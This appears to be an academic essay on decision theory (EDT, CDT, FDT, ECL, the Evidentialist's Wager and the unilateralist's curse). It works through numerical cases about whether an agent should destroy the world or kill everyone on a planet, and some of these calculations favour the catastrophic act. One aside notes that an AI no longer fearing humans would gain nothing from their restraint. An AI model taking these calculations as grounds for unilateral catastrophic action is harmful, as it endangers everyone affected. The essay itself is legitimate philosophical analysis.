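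Treutlein derives a general condition of this kind. A compromise benefits agents of one type if their gains from other types' cooperation outweigh their losses from their own type's cooperation, with gains and losses weighted by how common they believe each type to be. He includes doubts about whether another agent is similar enough in these beliefs. In the two-camp example, an agent gains 100 for each opponent who refrains and loses 10 for each ally who does. She should therefore refrain if she thinks more than one in eleven of the agents who decide as she does belong to the other camp. If she is certain they all share her values, no trade is possible.

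The case for restraint requires the table to show each camp losing more from its opponents' act than it would gain from its own. Suppose the replacement population would have 400 units of happiness instead of 220. A traditional utilitarian would then gain 190 from replacing everyone, while still losing only 100 if an opponent killed everyone. She should refrain only if her choice were nearly twice as strongly correlated with her opponents' choices as with her allies'. The negative utilitarian's gains and losses haven't changed, but she now has less reason to expect traditional utilitarians to match her restraint, because they are more tempted to act than she is.

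### Which compromise to choose

Besides refraining from extreme acts, the camps could help each other, or they could permit some extreme acts and forgo others. An agent has to decide which policy she hopes similar agents will also choose. Oesterheld proposes that all the correlated agents maximise the same compromise utility function, a weighted sum of their individual utility functions. With equal weights, an extreme act scores 10 − 100 = −90, so nobody performs it.

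He argues against favouring one's own values in the sum, because doing so is evidence that others are favouring theirs. If each camp gave its own values eleven times the weight of the other's, an extreme act would score 11 × 10 − 100 = 10, so everyone would act and both camps would be worse off than if nobody had.

Equal weights are hard to define, however. Multiplying all of one camp's utilities by 100 doesn't change what that camp would choose, but it gives the camp 100 times as much influence on the sum. Setting everyone's best outcome at 1 and worst at 0 doesn't solve the problem. In Oesterheld's example, a millionaire and a beggar want different things. If they weight their preferences equally, the millionaire spends half her resources on the beggar's wishes and gets very little back, so she has no reason to take part. Oesterheld tentatively prefers weights that give everyone the same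 expected gain from the compromise.

Treutlein agrees that everyone must maximise the same weighted sum to reach an outcome that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. But he would choose the outcome directly, by treating ECL as a bargaining problem. Although the distant agents can't actually bargain, he thinks similar agents might independently settle on the same solution if it rested on simple and plausible principles.

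His model needs a disagreement point, which is the outcome if there is no compromise. He suggests the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over that point. Rescaling one camp's utilities does not change the solution. In the two-camp example, if everyone acts, each camp gets 10 − 100 = −90 for every pair of opponents. If nobody acts, each gets 0, a gain of 90. The product of these gains is 8,100, higher than under any policy where some of them act, so the solution is complete restraint.

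### Whether opponents are similar enough

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts that ECL can guide the decisions of humans or early AI systems. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. If the correlation is more than ten times as strong within a camp as across camps, the two-camp argument supports the extreme act.

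Jim Buhler's *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* gives a reason to expect such a gap. He argues that two agents' decisions will be linked only if they accept compatible decision theories, form beliefs in similar ways and have seen compatible evidence. Agents who meet these conditions probably do so because of a common origin, such as shared genes or experiences, which also tends to produce common values. He compares them to two animals that look and behave exactly alike, which could have evolved separately but are probably related.

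Buhler also thinks the link is fragile. How a person responds to an argument may depend on her mood or on who presents it, so even two versions of her on different days might reach different conclusions. He asks who is more likely to decide as Alice does after lunch: Alice before lunch, or a random believer in superrationality from another part of the universe. Nearly everyone would choose the earlier Alice. (He wrote this in 2023, and when he later published it he said that he disagreed with some of it or thought it needed more support.)

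The lunch example shows that Alice resembles herself more than she resembles a stranger. It doesn't show how much more she resembles a stranger who shares her values than one who doesn't, which the two-camp comparison requires. People with a common origin can also belong to different camps. Negative and traditional utilitarians on Earth are the same species, and many have read the same philosophers, so a human negative utilitarian may reason more like a human traditional utilitarian than like an alien who also wants to minimise suffering. Treutlein thinks a large universe probably contains agents very similar to humans. If some of them live in civilisations much like ours, those civilisations will have both camps too.

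The ratio also depends on why the agent acts, as it did with Leslie's voters. If she acts because she thinks nothing could justify the worst suffering, her choice is evidence mostly about people who share that thought. If she acts because she believes one should do whatever one's theory requires, however terrible, her choice is evidence about single-minded people in both camps. Most people who seriously considered destroying the world would probably have both thoughts and couldn't easily tell which one determined their choice.

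There could even be a negative correlation across camps. Oesterheld considers whether one agent's cooperation might make others more likely to defect, and he shows that in a large group the average correlation can't be far below zero. But the average could be close to zero even if two camps of equal size were each perfectly united and always did the opposite of each other, because the positive correlations within the camps would almost cancel the negative ones across them. A shared influence could produce this kind of opposition. For example, strong pessimism about future lives would make a negative utilitarian more eager to end the world and a traditional utilitarian less eager to fill it with new people. In that case, an extreme act by one camp would be evidence of restraint by the other.

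ECL's defenders have several replies, though most predate DiGiovanni's article. Oesterheld says that an agent who follows EDT can have any values, so he sees no reason to think we are correlated only with near-copies who share our values. This shows that opponents could be correlated with us, but not how strongly.

In *ECL potential objections and FAQ*, Nguyen and Aldred (2024) answer people who think their evidential influence on others is small. They argue, much as Leslie did about voting, that tiny influences add up over enough agents. This doesn't answer someone who thinks their choice correlates less with their opponents' choices than with their allies', because the influences on allies add up too.

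Nguyen and Aldred admit that distant agents may have very different options and may be correlated only within separate clusters of similar decision-makers. The reply most relevant to the ratio is that all of these agents could still make the same commitment to do their best from now on for the combined values of the agents they cooperate with. If a negative utilitarian and a traditional utilitarian are both considering that commitment, they face nearly the same choice, so their different values matter less.

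Such a commitment would help only if it still held when the agent had the means to act. By then she already knows that she made it, so keeping it gives her no new evidence about who else made one. It gives her evidence only about whether others who made such commitments keep them when breaking them would serve their values. Here she may again have more in common with her allies, who face the same temptation.

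Nguyen and Aldred report an argument by MacAskill and colleagues that even a small degree of belief in EDT should often settle what to do, because far more is at stake if correlated choices count. Suppose an agent in the two-camp example gives EDT a 1% chance of being right and CDT a 99% chance, and weights their verdicts accordingly. With the original correlations, the extreme act is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 2,990 = −20, so she refrains. If δ across the camps is 0.01 instead of 0.05, the act is worth 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 1,010 = 20, twice its value under CDT alone. On this argument, she has reason to care about the ratio of the correlations, but she has reason to refrain only if that ratio is high enough.

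### When one side has much more power

So far the two camps have been equally large and equally dangerous. Suppose instead that one has ten times as many agents as the other, while each act has the same gain and cost as before. For every agent in the small camp there are then ten in the large one:

| | Everyone acts | Nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the large camp | 10 × 10 − 1 × 100 = 0 | 0 |
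| Value to the small camp | 1 × 10 − 10 × 100 = −990 | 0 |

The large camp gains nothing from mutual restraint. An agent in it should refrain only if her choice is more strongly correlated with her opponents' choices than with her allies', which is unlikely. Agents in the small camp can do less harm but have a stronger reason to refrain. Such an agent should refrain if the correlation with her opponents is more than a hundredth of the correlation with her allies.

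Bargaining doesn't remove the imbalance. If the disagreement point is that everyone acts, the Nash bargaining solution has the small camp always refrain and the large camp act about half the time (49.5%). Each camp is better off than if everyone acted. But if the large camp consists of negative utilitarians, under this compromise about half of them would kill everyone on their planets.

A camp can also be safe because its opponents can do little to harm it. If each of their acts would harm it by only 5, while each of its own still gained it 10, the correlation across camps would have to be twice the correlation within it for it to have reason to hold back. If its opponents can't act at all, as the Soviet Union couldn't before it had an atomic bomb, it gains nothing from their restraint. An AI system that no longer had anything to fear from humans would likewise gain nothing from theirs.

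Oesterheld replies that ECL can give some powerful agents a reason to be merciful, because the agents someone helps needn't be the ones who help her. Her choices may be correlated with those of agents who could help or harm her values but whom she can't affect. Someone with complete power over her planet could then treat her mercy towards weaker opponents as evidence that still more powerful agents are merciful about the things she values. This gives her no reason to be merciful if she thinks those agents already share her values, or are too unlike her for her choice to be evidence of theirs.

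She might also have had more reason to compromise before she knew how powerful she would be. Oesterheld imagines two agents who will each control part of a distant cake machine. One likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the opposite preference. Each can send some cake to himself or 20% more cake to the other. Before they know which flavour the machine makes, both do better on average by agreeing that all the cake will go to whoever likes it more. If the machine makes vanilla, the strawberry lover gets nothing and would have been better off without the agreement.

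Keeping the agreement anyway would be an updateless choice, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before she learned her situation. By the same reasoning, a camp that thinks it equally likely to be the large one or the small one should favour restraint, because mutual restraint is worth 0 to it, while the outcome in which everyone acts is worth −495 on average. Once it learns that it is the large camp, EDT without updatelessness no longer gives it this reason for restraint.

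Other camps may be left out of a compromise. Treutlein shows that when some agents cooperate, a third party can end up worse off than if nobody had cooperated. Two large camps might each stop harming the other but keep harming a small third camp, because neither needs its restraint. He also considers letting agents choose the disagreement point strategically, as a threat, and shows that the resulting bargain can be worse than if everyone simply pursued their own aims. ECL involves no actual threats, but he doesn't rule out that threats matter to it for the same reason that bargaining does.

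### Retaliation and reputation

Apart from EDT, a negative utilitarian also has ordinary reasons not to try to destroy the world. She would probably fail, and a failed attempt could provoke retaliation, turn people against everyone who prioritizes reducing suffering, and drive away allies whose help she needs for more modest aims. Knutsson notes that utilitarians have long replied similarly to smaller cases, such as a doctor who could kill one patient and use the organs to save five. They reply that in real life, killing is unlikely to be the best option.

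Suppose an attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding, with a gain of 10, and a 95% chance of failing, with a loss of 1 from the damage to her cause. Its expected value is 0.5 − 0.95 = −0.45, so she should not try, even if nobody else reasons as she does. Her opponents can give her more reason not to try by watching her, punishing attempts and offering her something she wants in return for peace. These measures work just as well if she follows CDT.

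Oesterheld thinks that causal cooperation matters more than superrationality when people on Earth deal with one another. They usually have other evidence about how those around them will behave, so their own choices add little evidence. They can also reward and punish one another, which agents in separate parts of the universe can't do.

In Smart's objection, however, the killer is certain to succeed. Nobody survives to retaliate or to think worse of negative utilitarians, so the causal reasons disappear. The evidential reason remains if she cares about distant worlds and is similar enough to her opponents there. A real plotter could never be certain of success, and under CDT even a small chance of failure might stop her. To assess the evidential reason, she would have to judge whether she is more like her distant opponents or her distant allies, and she will never observe either group.

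## Errors shared by people who reason alike

People who share all of an agent's values can still set back her aims, as opponents can, if they act on a mistake. They may overestimate how much suffering a war would prevent, or miss a flaw in an argument that has persuaded many others. Presumably most people who conclude that a catastrophe is justified are wrong. If an agent reaches that conclusion by the same kind of reasoning, her acting on it is evidence that they are acting on it too.

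Suppose her own act seems to be worth 5. The acts of people who reason as she does are worth −1 each on average, because most of them are wrong. Their evidential weights sum to 20, as they would if there were 100 such people with a δ of 0.2 each. By the general formula for correlated choices, acting compares with refraining as follows:

5 + 20 × (−1) = −15

Her act is evidence of 20 more acts by the others, which together would do four times as much harm as her act does good, so under EDT she should refrain. Under CDT she doesn't count those 20 acts when deciding, so she acts.

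### Whether she can believe that she is the exception

This calculation assumes that her own act is good and that most similar people's acts are bad. To see whether she can consistently believe both, suppose a quarter of the people who find the argument convincing are right, and their acts gain 11 each. The other three quarters are wrong, and their acts lose 5 each. The average is 0.25 × 11 − 0.75 × 5 = −1.

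If she knows of nothing that sets her apart from these people, her own act is worth −1 too. She should then refrain under CDT, without considering correlation. I suspect much of the appeal of the original thought comes from this ordinary humility about one's own judgement, which doesn't depend on her choice being evidence about anyone else's.

For her act to be worth 5, she must be 62.5% likely to be right. To get there from 25%, she needs evidence that is five times as likely if she is right as if she is wrong. Feeling certain isn't such evidence, since the people who are wrong feel certain too. She might get it by testing the argument in a way that usually exposes mistakes, such as giving it to a capable critic who wants to refute it.

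But passing such a test also affects whom her choice is evidence about. If she acts only because she passed, her act is evidence mainly about other people who act because they passed. Their acts are also worth 5 on average, so if their evidential weights summed to 20, the total would be 5 + 20 × 5 = 105, and the correlation would favour acting. If she would have acted without the test, her act reflects a readiness to act that she shares with people who failed it or never took it, and the figure of −15 is about right.

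So she can consistently believe that most similar reasoners err and that she probably doesn't. But the correlation counts against her act only if her reason for thinking herself right is different from whatever leads her to act. This is true of a head of government who has unusually good intelligence but would have launched on poor intelligence too.

### The unilateralist's curse

An agent's chance of being right also depends on how many other people could have done the same thing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider groups in which any member can carry out an initiative alone. All the members want what is best for everyone, and each acts on her own estimate of the initiative's value. The most optimistic member then decides for the whole group, so harmful initiatives go ahead too often. Bostrom et al. call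 this the unilateralist's curse, after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the item's value.

In one hypothetical case, scientists accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. A real case is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia, which many people could have done but which took only one. The grazier Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two in 1859 and reportedly said that a few "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

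In the model, an initiative has a true value V*, which is the same whoever carries it out. Each agent's estimate is V* plus a random error, and she acts if her estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and no more likely to be too high than too low. If F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, the chance that at least one of N agents acts is:

1 − F(−V*)^N

Suppose the true value is −1 and each error is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An agent then acts only if she overestimates the value by more than 1.

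| Number of agents | Chance that at least one acts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.58 |
| 25 | 0.99 |

None of the 25 agents is more reckless than the lone agent in the first row. The group is also less prone to the opposite error of failing to act when it should. If the true value were +1, the chance that at least one of five agents would act is above 99.9%. When any one agent can block an initiative, the bias is reversed, toward inaction. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the Norse god Baldr, whom the underworld would have released if everything in the world had wept for him, but one giantess refused.

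People who reason alike probably don't make independent errors. If all five agents made exactly the same error, they would all act or all refrain, and the chance that at least one acted would fall back to 0.16, the chance for a single agent. If half the variance of each error were shared, the chance would be about 0.41. So shared errors weaken the curse when one act has the same result as several, as with publishing a secret.

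Shared errors don't help when each act does separate harm, because the expected number of agents who act is 0.79 in all three cases. They only make it more likely that several act together. They also make one agent's act evidence about another's. With half the variance shared, an observer who knew that the true value was −1 would give a second agent a 39% chance of acting if the first acts and 11% if she refrains, so δ, the difference, would be 0.28. With independent errors, δ would be zero for this observer. But an agent who simply acts on her estimate already knows that estimate, so her act gives her no further evidence about what the others will do.

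### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity for people who are trying to serve the common good. When any one of them could act alone, each should become less likely to do so, by enough that the group would no longer be expected to act too often. They describe three ways to follow the principle.

The agents could share and discuss what they know, but discussion takes time, they may not know who the others are, and they may still disagree afterward. Sharing the information may itself be the dangerous act, as with the HIV discovery. A person planning a catastrophe will expect anyone she consults to try to stop her.

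Each agent could adjust her own estimate without any discussion by asking what the initiative would be worth if hers were the highest estimate in the group. Suppose the true values of initiatives are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors are as before. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that two agents should then act only on estimates above 0.54, and four only on estimates above 1. With four agents and a true value of −1, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance that somebody acts from 50% to 9%. If the true value is +1, somebody still acts 94% of the time. But people rarely have numerical estimates to adjust, and few could do the calculation.

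Finally, each agent could keep her own opinion but let the group decide. Any rule that gives the decision to one member removes the bias, even if that member is chosen for something arbitrary, such as height. In the example, the chance of a harmful act would stay at 16% however many agents there were. A majority vote does better, because at least three of the five would have to make a large error, which happens about 3% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest deferring to existing laws and customs. If the agents can't vote, each should act only if she thinks a majority would approve.

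They leave open who should get a vote. Suppose three people can carry out an act and two of them favour it, but it would affect millions of others, nearly all of whom oppose it. It seems wrong to count only the three. People who thought the act harmful may also never have acquired the means to do it, so a vote among those with the means is likely to overstate support for it. This is a serious problem for catastrophic acts, since the people who have prepared to carry one out are hardly a fair sample of those who have considered it.

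The unilateralist's curse also requires that the agents are estimating the same thing. A negative utilitarian and a traditional utilitarian might agree about every consequence of destroying the world and still disagree about whether to do it. Someone who believes in objective moral truth could say that at least one of them has misjudged the act's value, and apply the model to moral errors too. Without an assumption like this, the two utilitarians have conflicting aims, and averaging their opinions won't correct anyone's mistake.

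### When acting alone turns out well

Bostrom and colleagues raise an objection to their own principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers presumably thought a leak would do no good, so he would have kept quiet if he had imagined a vote among them. More generally, mavericks seem responsible for much of what people now regard as progress. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online critique, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle.

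They have several replies. Ellsberg might have won a vote that included outsiders. People may remember the mavericks who succeeded better than those who failed. In the past, excessive deference to authority may also have held back so many good initiatives that the curse partly made up for it. An earlier version of the article, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas 2013), adds that the mavericks may have been lucky. So many gambles succeeding by luck is less unlikely than it seems if their outcomes were correlated. If they all depended on whether science and innovation would turn out to be beneficial, humanity may have won a single large bet.

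History is a poor guide to the most extreme acts, because no one would have survived to record a maverick who killed everyone. The record would therefore look the same whether humanity had been safe or had narrowly escaped.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the model but thinks that institutions often keep the curse under control. Suppose a researcher uses a computer to search for malaria drugs and finds a promising molecule that may have side effects. She should pass it on, even though her many competitors make it likely that some bad candidates will get through, because later trials exist to catch them. Market societies likewise encourage entrepreneurs to try ideas that most people think worthless. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for small risks of extreme harm, for poorly regulated activities and for new technologies, where society has no such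 protection. An agent planning an irreversible catastrophe can't rely on others to catch her mistake, because there is no later stage at which they could correct it.

### Supposing that one's choice is decisive

The unilateralist's curse depends on agents acting on their first impressions. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an online article, applies a result by the political economists Feddersen and Pesendorfer to show that rational agents would not do this, even if they knew nothing about one another's opinions.

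Its example is the HIV discovery. Publishing is equally likely to be good or bad, and each of n scientists forms an independent impression that is correct with probability p, which is above one half. They all want the same outcome and decide simultaneously, and one is enough to publish. Suppose each publishes whenever her own impression is favourable, and one of them has a favourable impression. If somebody else is publishing, her choice makes no difference. So she should consider only the case in which nobody else is, which means that the other n − 1 scientists all have unfavourable impressions. In that case, the probability that publishing is good is:

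1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^(n − 2))

With five scientists whose impressions are 75% accurate, this probability is 1/28, or less than 4%. Her own impression alone would put it at 75%. She should therefore stay silent, and so should everyone else with a favourable impression.

But if they all stay silent whatever they think, she learns nothing about their impressions from their silence, so she is back to 75% and should publish. The only stable symmetrical policy in this example is for a scientist with a favourable impression to publish with some probability between zero and one. With fifteen scientists, that probability is about 15%.

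This works much better than acting on first impressions, but it still often fails. If publishing is bad, the chance that at least one of the fifteen publishes is 43%, compared with 99% if they follow their first impressions. If publishing is good, the chance that nobody publishes is 18%. With very many scientists, these figures settle at about 42% and 19%. A majority vote among the fifteen would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

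The figures also depend on how bad each mistake is. If a harmful publication is ten times as bad as a missed good one, a scientist should publish only if she is more than 91% sure that publishing would be good. If impressions are 75% accurate, nobody publishes. If they are 95% accurate and there are very many scientists, a harmful publication happens about 3.5% of the time, but the scientists miss about half of the good ones. Rational agents can therefore avoid most catastrophes by acting alone less often, but they also forgo many worthwhile acts.

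*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* presents this as a clarification, not a refutation, since Bostrom and colleagues also say that sufficiently rational agents could manage the curse without communicating. The main disagreement is about whether real people are rational enough. The article cites experiments in which individual jurors responded to the strategic effects of a rule requiring unanimity, and a study of federal auctions in which firms avoided the winner's curse. But firms can learn by bidding in many auctions, and people have no similar way to practise deciding whether to cause a catastrophe.

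People who reason alike also violate the assumption that impressions are independent. If all fifteen scientists relied on the same misleading report, they would share one impression, and a majority vote would be wrong 25% of the time, as often as any one scientist. An agent must also have some idea of how many others could act, which is hard to estimate when people plot in secret.

An agent doesn't need EDT to reason this way. In the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues consider identical agents who know that they will all follow the same policy. Because they all want the same outcome, no agent can improve on the policy that is best for everyone to follow by departing from it alone. So a superrational agent, who asks which policy everyone should follow, can settle on the same policy as a causal reasoner, who takes the others' policy as given. The two disagree in a prisoner's dilemma because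 each player can gain at the other's expense.

### What inaction, choice and character reveal

The head of government might draw three easily confused conclusions from thinking about people like her. She might notice that earlier leaders with the same weapons never struck, and infer that striking is a bad idea. She might take her own choice to strike as evidence that her rival will strike too. Or she might take it as evidence that she is reckless.

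| Evidence | What it suggests | Effect on the calculation | Can a causal theorist use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people could have acted and didn't | The act is worse than it seems | Lowers the value of her own act | Yes |
| She chooses to act | Similar people are acting too | Adds the value of their acts | Not to compare her options |
| She chooses to act | She has a trait that makes the act go badly | Lowers the value of her own act | Only if she revises her beliefs as she deliberates |

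Other people's inaction is ordinary evidence about the facts, and a causal theorist can use it as she would use an expert's opinion. Its strength depends on why they didn't act. Earlier leaders' inaction is good evidence if they considered a first strike and rejected it, but weak evidence if they never thought of it or feared only for their own careers. She can also suppose that her choice is decisive, because her act has effects only if it is.

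She can also treat her own inclination to strike as evidence that her rival will strike, as long as she uses the same estimate of that probability for both of her options.

Evidence about one's own character is harder to classify, because character can determine what an act will cause. The philosopher Andy Egan published the best-known example in 2007, and *Egan and Agents* quotes it. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He thinks the world would be much better without them, but he would much rather live in a world with psychopaths than die. He is also quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

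Suppose a world without psychopaths is worth 10 to Paul if he survives, his own death is worth −100, and leaving things alone is worth 0. He is 90% likely to be a psychopath if he presses the button and 1% likely if he doesn't. He initially thinks there is a 5% chance that he will press it, so his overall probability of being a psychopath is about 5.5%.

EDT values pressing at 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 100 = −89, so Paul should refrain. CDT, applied to his initial beliefs, values pressing at 0.945 × 10 − 0.055 × 100, or about 4, so he should press. Most people find this last conclusion absurd, and Egan offered the case as a counterexample to CDT.

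Some causal theorists reply that Paul hasn't finished deliberating. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a defence of FDT, describes the philosopher James Joyce's version of CDT, in which an agent must treat her own leanings as evidence. As Paul becomes more inclined to press, he becomes more confident that he is a psychopath, and pressing looks worse. Once he thinks he is 9.1% likely to be a psychopath, the two options are equally good. With these numbers, he is then also 9.1% likely to press, so he almost always refrains but might still press.

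Other philosophers deny that the button poses a special problem for CDT. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if Newcomb's problem doesn't refute CDT, Egan's cases don't either. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* concludes that CDT needs no modification.

FDT's verdict depends on what a psychopath is. *Cheating Death in Damascus* favours the view that psychopaths are people disposed to do certain things in certain circumstances. Paul's decision procedure then settles both whether he presses and whether he is a psychopath, so he should refrain. But psychopathy might instead be a condition that sometimes overrides a person's reasoning. In that case, whenever Paul's reasoning does decide whether he presses, its conclusion has no bearing on whether he has the condition. Under FDT, he would then use his initial 5.5%, and on these numbers he should press.

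A person considering a catastrophic act can ask the same question about her own judgement. In the earlier example, the agent's act gains 11 if she is right and loses 5 if she is wrong. Suppose careful people tend both to judge such acts correctly and to hold back from them, so that she is 25% likely to be right if she acts and 75% likely if she refrains. If she starts out 25% likely to act, her overall probability of being right is 62.5%, and the act is worth 5 under CDT. EDT instead uses the 25% chance that she is right if she acts, which makes the act worth −1, so under EDT she should refrain even if nobody else exists.

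Joyce's kind of deliberation restrains her much less than it restrained Paul. As she leans towards acting, she becomes less confident that she is right, but the options become equally good only when she is 87.5% likely to act. Paul stopped early because he could lose ten times as much as he could gain, while she could gain more than she could lose. So a causal theorist can treat her choice as evidence about her own reliability and still be likely to act. She also subtracts nothing for the 20 other people whose mistaken acts reduced the value of acting to −15 under EDT.

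## When the same reasoning favours the catastrophic act

Under EDT, an agent has a reason to act when her act is evidence that similar agents will act the same way, and their acts would do good by her own standards. That good can outweigh the harm her own act does.

Suppose a traditional utilitarian could painlessly kill everyone on her planet, which contains 110 units of happiness and 100 of suffering. By her values, killing everyone would lose 10. By a negative utilitarian's values, it would gain 100. Suppose also that negative utilitarians on distant planets could each found a society with 110 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, which would cost them 10 and be worth 100 to her. Neither side has a gentler way to help the other. As in the earlier two-camp example, each camp has 1,000 other members, with a δ of 0.2 within a camp and 0.05 between camps. Under EDT, killing everyone compares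 with leaving the planet alone as follows:

−10 − 1,000 × 0.2 × 10 + 1,000 × 0.05 × 100 = 2,990

Her act is evidence that 200 more of her allies destroy their planets, but also that 50 more happy societies exist. In the earlier example, the same correlations made the extreme act worth −2,990, because each camp helped the other by holding back. Here each camp can help the other only by making a sacrifice, and hers is to kill everyone on her planet. Under CDT, she would count only the loss of 10 and spare them.

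### The Evidentialist's Wager

She might not need to believe EDT to reach this conclusion, if a small degree of belief in it is enough to settle what to do. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, in *The Evidentialist's Wager*, defend that claim for altruists with three premises:

1. She should give EDT some chance of being correct, because well-informed decision theorists still disagree about it.
2. The universe probably contains very many agents whose choices are correlated with hers. They raise the stakes under EDT but not under CDT.
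3. An agent who is unsure which theory is correct should hedge, so a theory she thinks unlikely can still decide the matter if enough is at stake under it.

The main example is Newcomb's problem with medicine instead of money. One box holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. The other holds ten doses if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and none otherwise. The predictor is right 99% of the time. Under CDT, taking both boxes saves one more life than taking only the second. Under EDT, taking only the second box saves an expected 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives and taking both saves an expected 0.01 × 11 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.1, so taking only the second is better by 8.8 lives.

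Suppose the agent gives EDT only a 1% chance and weights the two verdicts accordingly. On her own, she should take both boxes, because 0.99 × 1 is more than 0.01 × 8.8. Now add n distant agents with the same problem, each one percentage point more likely to take one box if she does. She should take one box if:

0.01 × (8.8 + n × 0.01 × 8.8) > 0.99 × 1

The two sides are equal when n is 1,025. MacAskill and colleagues think n is probably far higher, since by one estimate Earth alone could sustain 10^16 future human lives.

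To defend hedging, they imagine that the agent can pay $5 for a book from the year 10,000 that proves which decision theory is correct. If she ought to follow the correct theory, whichever it is, she ought not to buy the book, because making the correct choice at once would save her the $5. But refusing to pay seems reckless when up to ten lives are at stake. They also ran a study in which people were more likely to take one box when more was at stake under EDT.

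Comparing the stakes requires a common scale, so MacAskill and colleagues assume that EDT and CDT assign the same values to outcomes and differ only in the probabilities they use. The comparison doesn't always favour EDT. In one of their cases, an agent can win money for charity, while her evil twin faces the same choice with half the money and gives his winnings to an organisation that undoes her good work. The twin reduces the stakes under EDT from $9,600 to $4,800, while the stakes under CDT stay at $10,000. MacAskill and colleagues think such cases are rare, because anyone whose choice is correlated with one other person's is probably correlated with a great many other people's.

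If the traditional utilitarian gives EDT a 1% chance of being correct, destroying her planet is worth 0.01 × 2,990 − 0.99 × 10 = 20. So she should kill everyone, even though she is 99% sure of a theory on which this only does harm. Any probability above 1 in 300 would be enough.

That seems a better reason to doubt the third premise than to kill everyone. MacAskill and colleagues themselves say it is an open question whether agents should hedge. An agent who is unsure which decision theory is correct may also be unsure how to hedge between them, then unsure how to settle that, and so on. If she follows the theory she thinks is most likely correct, she won't kill everyone.

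### Negatively correlated agents

The second premise assumes that similar agents tend to choose as the agent does. But some agents might be more likely to take both boxes if she takes one, which would make δ negative for them. If 1,000 agents lean one percentage point towards her choice and another 1,000 lean one point away from it, their effects cancel. The stakes under EDT then fall back to 8.8 lives, too few for a 1% belief in EDT to matter.

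MacAskill and colleagues reply that an exact balance would be a striking coincidence. If the negatively correlated agents outnumber the others, the stakes under EDT are high again, but EDT now recommends taking both boxes.

This doesn't help an agent who has no idea which group is larger. Under EDT she uses her own estimates, not the true numbers. If she thinks each group is equally likely to outnumber the other by a million agents, the expected difference is zero, however large the actual difference is.

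Their better reply is that she does have some idea, because she knows of people who reason much as she does and would need a special reason to think that most agents elsewhere do the opposite. Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, argues similarly that an agent surrounded mostly by opposites would be in a surprisingly special position. Even a slight lean towards a positive surplus is enough when the numbers are large. If she thinks the surplus of a million is 51% likely to be positive and 49% likely to be negative, her expected surplus is 20,000 agents, who add 20,000 × 0.01 × 8.8 = 1,760 lives to the stakes under EDT.

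This induction supports a positive correlation with agents in general, but not with every group whose acts matter to her. The traditional utilitarian's case for killing everyone depends on her correlation with negative utilitarians. If that δ were −0.05 instead of 0.05, her act would be worth −7,010 under EDT. Meeting many people who reason as she does gives her little evidence about whether people with opposed values would match her sacrifice, and the wager amplifies whichever estimate she starts with.

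If an infinite universe contains infinitely many copies of the agent facing the same two boxes, they will save infinitely many lives whatever they choose, so ordinary arithmetic can't rank the options. MacAskill and colleagues suggest comparing the options over larger and larger regions around the agent, and counting one as better if it has the higher expected value in every region beyond a certain size. If positively correlated agents are in the majority in all these regions, the stakes under EDT grow without limit, and any credence in EDT, however small, is enough to decide the choice.

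But this method makes the answer depend on where people are. If the people saved by negatively correlated agents all lived closer to her than the people saved by the others, taking both boxes could come out better, even though every person fared the same as before. MacAskill and colleagues therefore conclude only that people who want to be able to compare most infinite worlds will probably accept a view that supports the wager.

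### Gambling with the world

Many people would refuse a gamble with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying it. If the world is now worth 1 and a destroyed world is worth 0, the gamble has an expected value of 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so someone who maximises expected value should take it under both CDT and EDT. A risk-averse person can refuse. One way to represent risk aversion is to let utility rise more slowly than value. If utility is the square root of value, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.51 × √2 ≈ 0.72, and leaving the world alone has a utility of 1.

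Wilkinson argues that an evidentialist has little reason to be risk-averse in moral decisions. If she gambles, that is evidence that many similar agents are gambling too, and the more often a gamble is repeated, the closer its average result comes to its expected value.

Suppose there are 10,000 separate worlds, each in the hands of an agent who will choose exactly as she does, and each gamble succeeds or fails independently. If they all refuse, the worlds are worth 10,000 for certain. If they all gamble, the mean is 10,000 × 1.02 = 10,200. The standard deviation is the usual measure of how far a result is likely to fall from the mean, and here it is:

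2 × √(0.51 × 0.49) × √10,000 ≈ 100

The expected gain is two standard deviations, so the chance of ending up below 10,000 is about 2%. With square-root utility, gambling is worth about 101 and refusing is worth 100. About fourteen worlds would have been enough for this agent to prefer gambling. She should gamble even though about 4,900 of the 10,000 worlds will probably be destroyed.

Wilkinson extends the argument to the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk, which allows an agent to give less weight to her chances of doing better than the worst outcome. An agent who squares those chances values a single gamble at 0.51² × 2 = 0.52, so she refuses it, but she accepts once there are about 800 worlds.

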